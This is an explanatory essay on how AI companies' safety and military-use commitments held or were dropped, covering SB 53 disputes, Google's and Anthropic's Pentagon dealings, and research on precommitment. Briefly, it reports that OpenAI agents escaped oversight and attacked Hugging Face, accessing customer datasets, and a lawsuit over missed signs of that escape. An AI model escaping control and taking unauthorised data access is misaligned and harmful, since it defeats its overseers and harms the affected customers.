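The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, has accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 several times. Its first accusation, in early 2026, concerned the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, which had reached the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in OpenAI's framework. Midas argued that at that level the framework required safeguards against misbehavior by the model itself, which OpenAI didn't appear to have in place. OpenAI replied that Midas had misread the framework, but also called its own wording "ambiguous" (Fortune, 2026).

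The second dispute is easier for an outsider to check. In May, OpenAI published a new framework in which it promised to rate each new model from one to three in four categories of risk, including loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no such ratings in the safety reports for the models released since then, including GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied, and pointed to evaluations under an older framework. Midas objected that the older framework doesn't assess loss of control. Midas seems to have the stronger argument, because a promise to publish a number leaves less room for interpretation than a promise of appropriate safeguards.

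Under SB 53, only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, so neither Midas nor an OpenAI employee can. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. A company can also legally lower its standards if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," Tyler Johnston, the founder of Midas, told Fortune. Developers can therefore reduce their liability by promising less, which gives their lawyers a reason to keep the framework short and vague.

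The law also didn't cover the biggest incident of the year, OpenAI's July attack on Hugging Face, as Pho (2026) describes in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The agents had accessed five customer datasets, which is serious but far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which the company had originally opposed.

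### When outsiders can sue over a broken promise

Courts often don't treat a company's ethics statements as promises that outsiders can rely on. Hewlett-Packard strengthened and publicized its standards of business conduct after a scandal. In 2010, its chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned after the board found that he had violated them. The company's share price fell, and a union's retirement fund sued for securities fraud, arguing that the published standards had misled investors.

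The fund lost in Retail Wholesale v. Hewlett-Packard (2017), where a federal appeals court held that a code of conduct is "inherently aspirational". The company had described how people should behave without guaranteeing that everyone would. The court also worried that if a code were a guarantee, almost any misconduct by an executive could become securities fraud. That concern is sensible, but the result is odd for investors, who weren't entitled to rely on the same standards to which the board could hold Hurd.

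A company can face legal action over specific statements of fact. In 2002 the California Supreme Court let a lawsuit proceed against Nike over its claims about pay and safety in the factories that made its shoes, and Nike settled the next year. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission settled with Everalbum, a photo app that had promised to delete users' photos when they deactivated their accounts but had kept them. The company had to delete those photos and the face-recognition models it had built with users' photos.

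By the same logic, the camera firm would take little legal risk by advertising that it "cares about workers' privacy". But if it advertises that it deletes footage after 30 days and then keeps it for two years, a regulator could call that deception. The warehouse could also sue, because the limit is in its contract. The workers in the footage aren't parties to that contract, so they usually couldn't enforce it unless its wording shows that the parties meant to give them rights. A sentence stating that intention would give the red line much more force, so the firm's lawyers would probably try to remove the sentence.

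States are now using deception law against AI companies. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, alleging that it had suppressed internal safety warnings while marketing ChatGPT (Fortune, 2026). The state's Attorney General brought the case partly under its law on deceptive and unfair trade practices.

California's suit that November over the Hugging Face attack is more closely connected to standards set in advance. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. It also alleges that the company "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. If the state can prove this, the internal policies will help it show that the public assurances were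 misleading. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes OpenAI's response that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

California brought the case under its older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. It wants court orders, restitution, any profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 from each defendant per violation, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The $2,500 is far less than SB 53's $1 million, but the number of violations can be very large. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 for each of more than 240,000 violations.

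The main routes compare as follows:

| Route | Who can bring a claim | What they must show | What they can win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | A dismissed employee, in states that allow it | The employer dismissed them for refusing to violate a clear public mandate | Damages, sometimes punitive |
| Employment contract | An employee to whom the company made the promise | A specific promise that no disclaimer cancels | Usually lost pay |
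| Labor law | Employees other than supervisors, through the labor board | They acted together over working conditions | Reinstatement and back pay |
| Retaliation under SB 53 and related California law | An employee of a covered AI developer | A protected report contributed to the punishment | Damages, legal fees and court orders |
| Breach of an SB 53 framework | California's attorney general only | A large developer didn't follow its own framework | Up to $1 million per violation, paid to the state |
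| Consumer deception | Regulators, and in California consumers who lost money or property | A misleading claim, usually a specific one | Penalties for the state, refunds and court orders |
| Securities fraud | Investors | A false statement of fact, not an aspiration, that cost them money | Their investment losses |

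## Google and Anthropic under pressure to drop their limits

None of those legal routes would have done much to preserve Google's limits on military work. Most of the limits were company policy, which Google's leaders could change whenever they chose. Anthropic had agreed its limits with the Pentagon in a contract, so the Pentagon had to ask Anthropic to give them up. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted both companies to allow any lawful use of their AI. By then Google had deleted most of its limits that conflicted with this demand.

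### DeepMind's sale and Project Maven

Google bought DeepMind, an independent AI laboratory in London, in 2014. According to Hassabis, whom Turner quotes, the sale agreement barred any use of DeepMind's technology "for military or intelligence purposes". But after the sale, the people with the best reason to enforce this ban worked for Google, the company it bound.

In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, Perrigo (2025) told Hassabis that DeepMind had since restructured and that several militaries, including those of the US and Israel, were buying its technology. Hassabis denied having compromised and said the world had become much more dangerous, but he didn't say when the promise had ended.

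Google's first large dispute over military AI was about Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, partly for choosing targets. Google had a contract to help. In April 2018, roughly 4,000 employees signed a petition against it, by The Next Web's count. Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, reported that dozens resigned the following month. Google decided not to renew the contract. The employees had no written standard to cite, but they won because there were many of them and they opposed one specific contract.

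### The list of 2018

On June 7, 2018, Google published its AI principles, which Google described as "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". They consisted of seven objectives and a list of four kinds of AI application that the company would not pursue:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm (where there was a material risk, Google would go ahead only if the benefits substantially outweighed it)
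- weapons, and other technologies whose principal purpose or implementation is to injure people
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms
- technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights

The first item lets Google decide by weighing the benefits and risks itself. The other three are red lines, though someone would still have to interpret phrases like "internationally accepted norms". Google also said it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare and search and rescue, so the principles were not a promise to avoid the Pentagon.

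That October, Google withdrew from the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles, and that it lacked some of the certifications the contract required. The missing certifications might have been enough reason to withdraw, but employees had now seen their company turn down a very large customer and cite a published standard as one of its reasons.

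DeepMind also signed the 2018 pledge against lethal autonomous weapons, as did Hassabis, Dean and other senior staff. Google could edit its own principles, but not a pledge its executives had signed in their own names.

### Project Nimbus

The list was in force in 2021, when Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to provide cloud services to the Israeli government. Breese (2026) reports in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* that the contract bars the companies from shutting down the services or denying them to particular parts of the government. Google says the work is "not directed at highly sensitive or classified military workloads". In 2022, leaked training materials showed that Israeli government departments, including the defense ministry, could use Google's tools for face detection and object tracking.

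Google's statement and the leaked materials can both be true, because a contract for cloud services can be intended mainly for ordinary government work while soldiers use the services too. Google's list mostly depended on what a technology was for, so it was a poor test for a product that customers can use for almost anything.

The contract also left Google with very little it could do about a breach. Suppose a review had found that a ministry was using face detection for surveillance that violated accepted norms. Google had told the public it would not deploy AI for this, but it had also promised Israel not to cut off any ministry. Israel could have sued Google for breaking its promise to Israel, but Google's employees had no comparable way to enforce its promise to the public.

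### How Google removed the list

On February 4, 2025, about two weeks after President Trump's inauguration, Google replaced its principles. Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president, announced the change in a post titled *Responsible AI*. They wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology used by billions of people, and that governments and international bodies had since published their own frameworks. They also described a global competition for leadership in AI, which they believed democracies should win, and said that companies sharing democratic values should help support national security.

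Google's new principles no longer included a list of applications it would not pursue. Their three themes were bold innovation, responsible development and collaboration. Google promised to stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and to assess whether the benefits of its work substantially outweighed the risks.

Google's announcement didn't mention that it had removed the limits on weapons and surveillance. In the letter from the Office of Senator Markey, he and two other senators complained about the omission and asked why Google had dropped the limits. They also asked whether it would consult its workers before developing anything that conflicted with the 2018 text. When AFP asked about the change for *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025), a Google spokesperson pointed to the announcement. Google left the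 2018 page online with a one-line note at the top that it had updated its principles, so readers could find what was missing by comparing the two texts.

Hassabis was more forthcoming ten days later in Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025). He said large language models were now so widely available that "a lot of that is commoditized", and that "Western democratic values are under threat". He still opposed lethal autonomous weapons and was confident that Google had the right committees and senior people to weigh difficult cases.

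If a military can get a similar model elsewhere, Google's refusal won't prevent much harm. But a red line also determines what a company's own employees have to help build, whatever other companies sell. The availability argument is also less convincing because, a year later, the Pentagon was pressing the leading American laboratories for their models instead of settling for freely available ones.

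In April 2025 Hassabis told Perrigo, "Nothing's changed about our principles." He said they had always been about weighing benefits against harms, and that the commitment to international law remained. He was right on both points. The 2018 text required Google to weigh benefits against risks in its first objective and again in the first item on the list. But it also banned weapons and some kinds of surveillance whatever the benefits, and Google had removed those bans. Hassabis's description fits the 2025 principles well but omits the bans that made the 2018 principles distinctive.

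### The classified deal of April 2026

On January 9, 2026, a Pentagon memo gave AI contractors 180 days to accept "any lawful use" terms. In late February, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic became public, Turner wrote a petition asking Dean, Google's chief scientist, to use his influence against a deal on those terms. About 250 people at DeepMind and Google Research signed it within a day or two. In March, Dean and other researchers at Google and OpenAI signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. The New York Times reported that month that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google, partly because of the brief and partly because Google had withdrawn from Maven.

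Senior managers assured Turner that Google's leaders wouldn't accept "all lawful use" terms. On Monday, April 27, more than 600 employees asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to reject classified military work. More than 20 of them were directors, senior directors or vice presidents, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). Google signed the deal at 4 p.m. the same day, according to a person familiar with it cited in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026).

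Google's agreement lets the Pentagon use its AI for "any lawful government purpose", according to Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026). The agreement's provisions on surveillance and autonomous weapons aren't binding. A legal researcher told Nolan for *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026) that Google also has to remove technical safeguards that block lawful government uses.

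Google defended the deal publicly, saying it was "proud to be part of a broad consortium of leading AI labs" supporting national security, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that on May 1 the Department of War, as the administration now calls the Defense Department, named Google among eight companies with agreements for its classified networks.

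Google was less open with its staff. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that many colleagues didn't know about the deal, because the company never announced it internally. Google circulated a memo about responsible AI and military partnerships but didn't explicitly acknowledge the deal in it.

### What employees lost with the list

When objecting to the censored search app for China in 2018, Jack Poulson could name the item on the list that Google seemed to be breaking. A manager who disagreed had to explain why that item didn't apply. The people who wrote to Pichai in 2026 had no such item to cite. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) quotes them as writing that "these systems can centralize power and that they do make mistakes". This is a reasonable argument from people who build the systems, but Pichai could disagree with it without breaking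 any promise.

The protesters also had to choose their own limit, and they asked Google to refuse all classified work, which it had never promised to do. Turner doubted this was the right limit but signed because it seemed better than having none. If the old list had still been in force, the signers could have asked Google to keep its promises on weapons and surveillance, and people who had no objection to other classified work could have joined them more easily.

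With no company standard to hold Google to, Turner looked to Dean's 2018 pledge, and thought it obliged Dean to threaten to leave if Google signed the deal. Putting pressure on this one executive could have worked, because Dean helped lead Google's main AI project and would have been very hard to replace. But Google could sign without Dean, and it was debatable whether Dean had broken the pledge, since the deal fails to forbid autonomous weapons, which is different from building one. Turner replies that working on AI for a military that wants such weapons, with no power to restrict how the AI is used, amounts to supporting them.

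Employees could still cite the sentence on international law that Google kept in its 2025 revision. René Mayrhofer, a director who worked on Android security, came close to doing this in a farewell note, arguing that the current US government's idea of a lawful purpose had already violated international law repeatedly (Business Today, 2026). But Google's leaders now also weigh benefits against harms in private, and an employee who disagrees with the result can't see how they reached it.

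### The drone contest Google left

Google did turn down one military project in 2026. It had advanced in a $100 million Pentagon contest to build technology for directing swarms of autonomous drones by voice, but told the government on February 11 that it was leaving. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) cites records showing that the decision followed an internal ethics review. This is the best evidence for Hassabis's claim that Google still has a working process, since the review seems to have stopped a weapons-related project a year after Google dropped its ban on weapons.

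Reviewers need to know how a technology will be used before they can assess it. The contest was for one product with an obvious use. In the classified deal, however, Google agreed to any lawful use, and its reviewers couldn't know what most of those uses would be.

In public, Google instead cited a lack of resources, and a spokesperson said the company wanted to focus on "initiatives where our models are most effective", according to BGR's *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build America's Next-Gen Drone Swarms*. Google may have been trying to be tactful toward a customer, but employees can't use a refusal as a precedent if the company attributes it to a lack of resources.

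Google's main decisions about military and government work don't line up neatly with the years in which it had a list:

| Decision | Was the list in force? | What Google did |
|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | No, Google wrote it afterwards | Let the contract end |
| $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, 2018 | Yes | Withdrew its bid |
| Project Nimbus, 2021 | Yes | Signed |
| $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract, 2022 | Yes | Won a share |
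| Drone swarm contest, February 2026 | No | Withdrew |
| Classified AI deal, April 2026 | No | Signed |

Google declined one of the three contracts that came up while it had the list, and two of the three that came up when it didn't. Six decisions are far too few to measure the list's effect, especially since Google may have quietly avoided other work because of it. But they make it hard to claim that the list kept Google out of military work, or that its removal alone explains the 2026 deal.

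### Who left

Mayrhofer announced the decision to leave in June, calling it "unavoidable" after the Pentagon deal, and Turner left on June 9. Andreas Kirsch, an AI researcher, resigned in early October. Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) quotes a BBC interview in which Kirsch said that Google seemed to have no right to veto how the Pentagon used its AI.

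Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who had worked on making power grids more efficient, resigned on October 20 over the contracts with the United States and Israel. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she had stopped working in late April, using sick leave and holiday. She had first tried to object internally. In 2025 she asked to discuss Nimbus at a team meeting, but a senior manager refused. She then posted news articles in internal channels. She told Breese that Google deleted those containing the word "genocide" under a rule against aggressive language.

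In August, Dean and three other leading Google researchers left to found Discovery Loop, a start-up that plans to automate scientific experiments. Turner welcomed Dean's departure as consistent with the pledge. But there is no public evidence that Dean left because of the Pentagon deal, and people often leave large companies to found start-ups.

Google told the BBC that it has a consistent process for reviewing public-sector contracts, which includes checking them against its principles, and channels where employees can raise concerns without retaliation. Its contracts with staff barred them from ever criticizing the company. Breese reports that in early November, after Liguori had spoken out despite this rule, an executive told UK employees that Google would not enforce it against people who criticize the company after leaving. This was a real concession, but it does not help people who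 want to object and keep their jobs.

The departures may have weakened the opposition. A current employee told the BBC that people who had joined for DeepMind's original mission could leave and people starting their careers could take their places, in "a changing of the guard". The newcomers would never have worked under the 2018 list, so they might not see the 2026 contract as a break with it.

### How Anthropic kept two limits and lost a customer

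Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon ruled out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, Hegseth gave the company until February 27 to accept any lawful use of its models. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage or spy on military systems. Anthropic refused the day before the deadline.

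Hegseth then ordered the Pentagon to bar its contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026). The ban would have threatened much more than Anthropic's military sales, because many of its largest customers also work for the Pentagon. The Pentagon later narrowed the ban to contractors' military work. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal on the day of the deadline.

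Anthropic did not refuse to work on weapons, though people sometimes say it did. During the same negotiations, it entered the drone contest that Google left. This may well have been consistent with its limits, since a commander would have directed the swarm by voice and Anthropic objected only to weapons that remove humans entirely. Google's reviewers apparently applied a stricter standard to that one project than Anthropic did, without a published rule.

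Anthropic challenged the designation under two statutes, in two courts. In August a federal court in California ruled that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for its speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other statute. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear that case, according to The Next Web. The September ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

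The majority in September accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. But the best protections against misuse, such as monitoring and the power to suspend service, also give a supplier influence over its product. If the ruling survives, a company that can enforce its limits may be more exposed to a designation than one that only writes them down.

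Anthropic kept its promise to its employees and customers by refusing to drop its limits, but the Pentagon could get AI without those limits from eight other companies. The refusal also started a public argument about surveillance and weapons, and OpenAI had to renegotiate part of its own deal after a backlash. It's less clear that the refusal reduced the risk of AI being used for either.

### How Anthropic loosened its own policy

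The same week it refused the Pentagon, Anthropic weakened a different commitment. Since September 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy had required it to pause developing more powerful models if it couldn't put the necessary safeguards in place in time. The February 2026 version dropped that requirement. Anthropic now separates the steps it will take on its own from those it thinks the whole industry should take, and publishes safety goals and regular reports on its progress.

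Anthropic said that a pause by one company could make the world less safe if others carried on. Developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and the company that paused would lose the ability to do useful safety research on the most advanced models. In 2023, Anthropic had also hoped that its policy would encourage other companies and governments to adopt similar rules. By 2026, it had concluded that governments were prioritizing competition and growth.

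The explanation has some force, since a pause that only hands the lead to a less careful rival might sacrifice a great deal and protect nobody. But Anthropic already had rivals in 2023, and a promise to pause matters most when competitors keep going. If competition is a good enough reason to drop the promise, it's hard to think of a realistic situation in which Anthropic would have kept it. Anthropic would have done better to promise from the start to pause only if its main competitors did the same. That would have impressed fewer people, but those who relied on the promise would have known when it applied.

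The same leaders therefore held firm on one commitment and loosened another within days. The two cases differed in who wanted the change and what Anthropic stood to lose. Dropping the Pentagon limits would have meant yielding to a public threat, whereas Anthropic could change its scaling policy on its own initiative. Refusing the Pentagon put a lot of revenue at risk, but a long pause in training would have threatened Anthropic's place among the leading laboratories, which is central to its strategy.

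### Open and quiet revisions

Anthropic and Google both weakened a published commitment, and both cited competition. Anthropic made it easier for outsiders to find out what had changed. It described its new policy as a major revision, explained why it no longer promised to pause alone, and listed the change in its changelog. Google announced that it had new principles but did not point out that it had removed the prohibitions.

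Google announced its revision publicly, and Hassabis discussed it with reporters soon afterwards. In the announcement, Google gave general reasons for updating AI principles, but it did not explain why a growing AI industry required it to drop its ban on weapons.

If a company gives a specific reason for dropping a limit, people can later check whether it still applies. If Anthropic says it can't pause because its competitors won't, then an agreement among them to pause would remove the obstacle, and Anthropic's employees could ask it to restore the promise. Google's employees have no similar condition to point to, because "an increasingly complex geopolitical landscape" could justify the 2025 change indefinitely.

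Quiet changes also make people suspicious of a company's other commitments. In a farewell note, Mayrhofer accused Google's management of having "quietly abandoned" its goal of becoming carbon-neutral because of the energy that AI models use, and then raised the military contracts. Whether or not the first complaint was fair, Mayrhofer no longer saw the changes as separate decisions.

Being open about a revision doesn't make up for the commitments it removes. Someone who relied on Anthropic to pause is no safer after reading a careful explanation of why it won't. California's SB 53 has the same limitation, since it requires large developers to explain such changes but doesn't prevent them.

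### Why the outcomes differed

Staff had less bargaining power at Google in 2026 than in 2018. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had roughly 85,000 employees during the Maven protest and around 190,000 by 2026. Nearly 5% of the workforce signed the first petition. Even by a later count of about a thousand signatures, only around half a percent signed the letter to Pichai, although many employees hadn't heard of it. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that cost-cutting and layoffs had weakened employees' leverage and made it harder to organize, and that Google had shut down its internal social network and many of its mailing lists after the 2018 protest. (She isn't the reporter who interviewed her.)

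Google's employees may regain some of this bargaining power. Law360's *Google Inks Deal With Prospect Union Under New UK Rules* reports that the British union Prospect won the right in November to speak to the company's UK staff. But weak bargaining power explains only why the protest failed, not why Google's leaders wanted the deal that employees were protesting.

Government pressure explains the timing of the 2026 deals better than anything else. The Pentagon set a deadline for its contractors, and it punished Anthropic as a warning to others two months before Google signed. Google had a lot to lose from a hostile administration, which was also pursuing antitrust cases against it. But Anthropic faced the harshest pressure of any company and refused, so pressure alone can't explain what Google did. Google had also removed its list almost a year before the January memo. Its leaders may have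 anticipated what the new administration would want, or they may have believed the reasons they gave.

Leadership probably made the most difference to whether a limit survived. Amodei still believed in Anthropic's two limits when the Pentagon challenged them. Hassabis had stopped believing in fixed prohibitions by 2025 and preferred to trust the judgment of the people making the decisions. The same explanation fits Anthropic's scaling policy, because the company's leaders gave up the promise to pause once they no longer thought it wise. Leaders seem to keep the limits they still agree with, although people usually expect more from a commitment.

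The wording and location of the limits affected what leaders had to do to get around them. Even if Google had kept its list, it could probably have signed the April deal by arguing that injuring people is not the "principal purpose" of a general-purpose AI model. But it would have had to make that argument to employees who could quote the list back. It might also have had to explain how it could promise not to deploy AI for certain surveillance while allowing the Pentagon any lawful use. Because Google had dropped the list in February 2025, it didn't need to interpret the limits generously or override them.

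Google could have made its limits harder to remove by putting them in its contracts. If its 2022 cloud contract with the Pentagon had excluded weapons and mass surveillance, deleting the list of limits from its website would not have changed either side's obligations. The Pentagon would have had to ask for an amendment, as it did with Anthropic, and Google would have had to agree. Google's leaders might well have done so, but they would at least have been deciding about a particular customer and use, at a time when their employees had a reason to pay attention.

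## Evidence on whether committing in advance changes behavior

Nobody can tell from Google's or Anthropic's record what either company would have done without written limits. To measure the effect of a commitment, researchers have to compare people who made one with similar people who didn't. No such comparison seems to exist for real technology projects. The evidence comes instead from hypothetical dilemmas, hiring exercises, medical trials and a program for smokers, and some of it applies to a software team much better than the rest.

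### Codes of ethics

The experiment closest to a software team's situation is *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018). The researchers recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 American professionals with at least five years' experience. Each participant imagined joining a company as lead developer and answered 11 short dilemmas by choosing one of two actions or "unsure". The researchers showed about half of them, chosen at random, a short version of the ACM code with a link to the full text, and told them it was the backbone of the company's culture. They told the rest only that the company had strong ethical standards.

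Seeing the code of ethics made no statistically significant difference to the answers on any dilemma, for students or professionals. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which diesel cars ran more cleanly whenever their software detected an official test. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who saw the code of ethics and 21 of the 56 who didn't said they would write the test-evading software.

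The experiment could have missed a fairly large effect. On a dilemma about the responsibility to report a problem, 71% of the professionals who saw the code chose the same action, compared with 59% of the others. A difference of that size would matter to a company if it were real, but in groups of about 50 it can easily arise by chance. Both groups had also heard that the company cared about ethics, so the researchers were comparing a detailed code with a vague endorsement, rather than with no mention of ethics. They also measured what people said they would do, not what they did.

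McNamara and colleagues cite six studies from other fields that found fewer unethical decisions where there was a code, and two that found no effect. Their own result is good reason to expect little from handing a professional code to new hires. It is weaker evidence about a page like the camera team's, because the participants hadn't helped write the code and no colleague would hold them to it.

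Their result about the Volkswagen scandal may be more useful. When the researchers asked students about news stories, nineteen mentioned the scandal, and none of those nineteen would have written the cheating software. Students who didn't mention it were significantly more willing to write it. People who follow such news may be more careful anyway, but a team could easily put a real case beside each red line. The camera team already has the case of the driver whose former employer used safety cameras to decide whom to fire.

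Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño (2010), in *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels*, pooled more than 30 years of research on unethical choices at work. After they controlled for other features of the workplace, merely having a code of conduct made no detectable difference. Enforcing a code was associated with fewer unethical choices.

Enforcing a code of ethics plausibly improves behavior, but employers who enforce their codes probably also differ in whom they hire and promote, which may explain part of the improvement. According to *Good apples in good barrels*, the conclusion also rests on a limited number of studies. The article itself found that conscientious people respond more to enforcement, though they presumably need it least.

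### Reminders and signatures

Signing a document may make people behave better, whatever it says. For several years, *Signing at the beginning makes ethics salient* (Shu, Mazar and colleagues, 2012) was well-known evidence for a similar idea. It reported two laboratory experiments and one with a car insurer's customers, who had to state how far they had driven. Customers who signed an honesty statement at the top of the form reported about 10% more miles than those who signed at the bottom, although higher mileage could raise their premiums. Government agencies adopted the idea of signing first.

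In 2020 the five original researchers and two colleagues published *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty*. They repeated one of the laboratory experiments with 1,235 people, ran five looser versions with 4,559 more, and found no effect. The following year the blog Data Colada showed that someone had almost certainly fabricated the insurance data. For example, the recorded mileages were spread evenly between zero and 50,000, whereas real drivers' mileages cluster around typical distances. The journal retracted the 2012 paper that September.

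A related finding also failed to replicate. Mazar, Amir and Ariely reported in 2008 that people who first tried to recall the Ten Commandments cheated less on a puzzle task, claiming 1.45 fewer solutions than people who recalled books they had read. Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues (2018) coordinated 25 laboratories that repeated the experiment, following a plan set in advance. In the main analysis of 4,674 people, those who recalled the commandments claimed 0.11 more solutions, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

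In these experiments, people reflected briefly on morality, and no colleague later checked what they did. The results weaken the case that a signing ceremony, a values poster, or a mention of ethics will by itself make people behave better. The experiments didn't test whether a signed page helps someone object, or whether a checklist like the one Loukides proposes works.

### Choosing the criteria before seeing the answer

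Better evidence comes from experiments in which people choose their criteria before they see what they will judge. In *Constructed Criteria*, Uhlmann and Cohen (2005) asked participants to evaluate a man or a woman for the job of police chief. Some applicants were streetwise and others were well educated. Participants tended to decide that the job required whichever strength the man had. In a later experiment, participants committed to the hiring criteria before they learned the applicant's sex, and the discrimination disappeared.

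A product manager who has just seen how much a warehouse will pay for safety scores might sincerely conclude that preventing injuries was always more important than privacy. If the team had ranked the two earlier, the manager would find it harder to change the ranking.

The 2005 samples were small, and a much larger study has since not found the original bias. *Creative destruction in science* (Tierney, Hardy and colleagues, 2020), which Uhlmann co-wrote, reused materials from the first 2005 experiment. Male evaluators slightly preferred the women, although 184 of the 194 scientists who forecast the results had expected the men to favor male candidates. Participants who considered themselves especially objective still bent the criteria, but in the women's favor.

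Tierney and colleagues didn't repeat the experiment on committing to criteria, so the claim that commitment removes hiring bias still rests on one small, old experiment. The bias it studied may have changed direction since.

*Pre-commitment and Updating Beliefs* (Ebersole, 2019) is a stronger test of the same idea. Parents and people who expected to have children read about studies that compared day care with care at home, used different methods and reached different conclusions. Participants who read the results straight away tended to find fault with the method of whichever study contradicted their beliefs. Among those who first had to say which method they considered more valid, judgments of the studies were no longer linked to prior beliefs. This group also changed their minds more in response to the evidence.

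In other experiments, Ebersole had people predict their scores on a hard anagram test, with some reporting their prediction before the test and others only afterwards. The predictions reported beforehand were further from the actual scores, and the people who made them revised their opinion of their own verbal ability more. The camera team could easily do something similar by having everyone write down the night-time miss rate they expect before the tester reports the actual rate. A manager who had written "3%" would find it harder to treat 9% as roughly what everyone had assumed.

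The child care experiment can't show whether committing to criteria in advance reduces wishful thinking, though it may well do so. Some participants believed that home care was better but planned to use day care, so they had reason to hope they were wrong. When Tierney and colleagues reanalyzed the data, they found that these participants' judgments followed their beliefs rather than their hopes, so there was no wishful thinking for the commitment to remove. This limit matters for companies, where wishful thinking is most of the problem because people's bonuses and jobs can depend on the answer.

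### What happens when scientists fix their plans

Scientists have a similar problem when they analyze data. If they can choose among several analyses after seeing the results, they can pick one that supports their hypothesis, often without realizing it. Journals make this worse by preferring to publish positive results. In a registered report, the journal reviews the plan and decides whether to publish the study before anyone knows the outcome.

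*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports.

The results of the hiring experiment, the child care study and the registered reports probably have the same explanation. If the criteria aren't fixed in advance, people can choose ones that suit the result after seeing it. Fixing them early prevents this, but it doesn't stop someone from releasing a product they know has failed.

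The difference between 96% and 44% also overstates the format's effect, because researchers choose whether to use it and may save registered reports for hypotheses they already doubt. More than half of the 71 registered reports tried to replicate earlier work, which few of the ordinary papers did. But only half of the 30 registered reports that were original studies had positive results, so replications don't explain the whole gap. Companies also choose whether to volunteer for strict release conditions, and those that do might have been careful anyway.

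Selection is less of a concern when everyone has to commit. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined large heart-disease trials funded by one American institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 showed that the treatment worked. After 2000, when researchers had to register their main outcome publicly in advance, only 2 of 25 did. Other things also changed over those years. For example, better standard care may have made further improvements harder to find. But researchers couldn't pick which trials to register, so selective registration can't explain the drop.

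A public plan isn't enough if nobody compares it with the result. When journals decide on publication in the usual way, comparisons of similar studies with and without a posted plan have produced mixed results, and some found positive findings at least as common in the studies with a plan. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals against their registered plans. In 58, the researchers had left out planned outcomes or added new ones without saying so, seriously enough that Goldacre's team wrote to the journal. The journals published only 23 of the letters, although all five had endorsed guidelines against such undisclosed changes.

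Most of these researchers presumably didn't think they were breaking a promise. The camera team's tester could break a commitment in the same way, for instance by dropping a few night clips as "unrepresentative", so the team should have someone else compare the final report with the page.

With a registered report, the journal promises to publish the study whatever the result, so the researcher still gets a publication if the hypothesis fails. Release conditions rarely come with a similar promise. If the product manager's bonus depends on the launch date, setting the test in advance still leaves everyone with the same reason to want a pass. Leadership could agree at the start that a failed test will delay the launch and won't count against anyone in a performance review.

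### Putting something at stake

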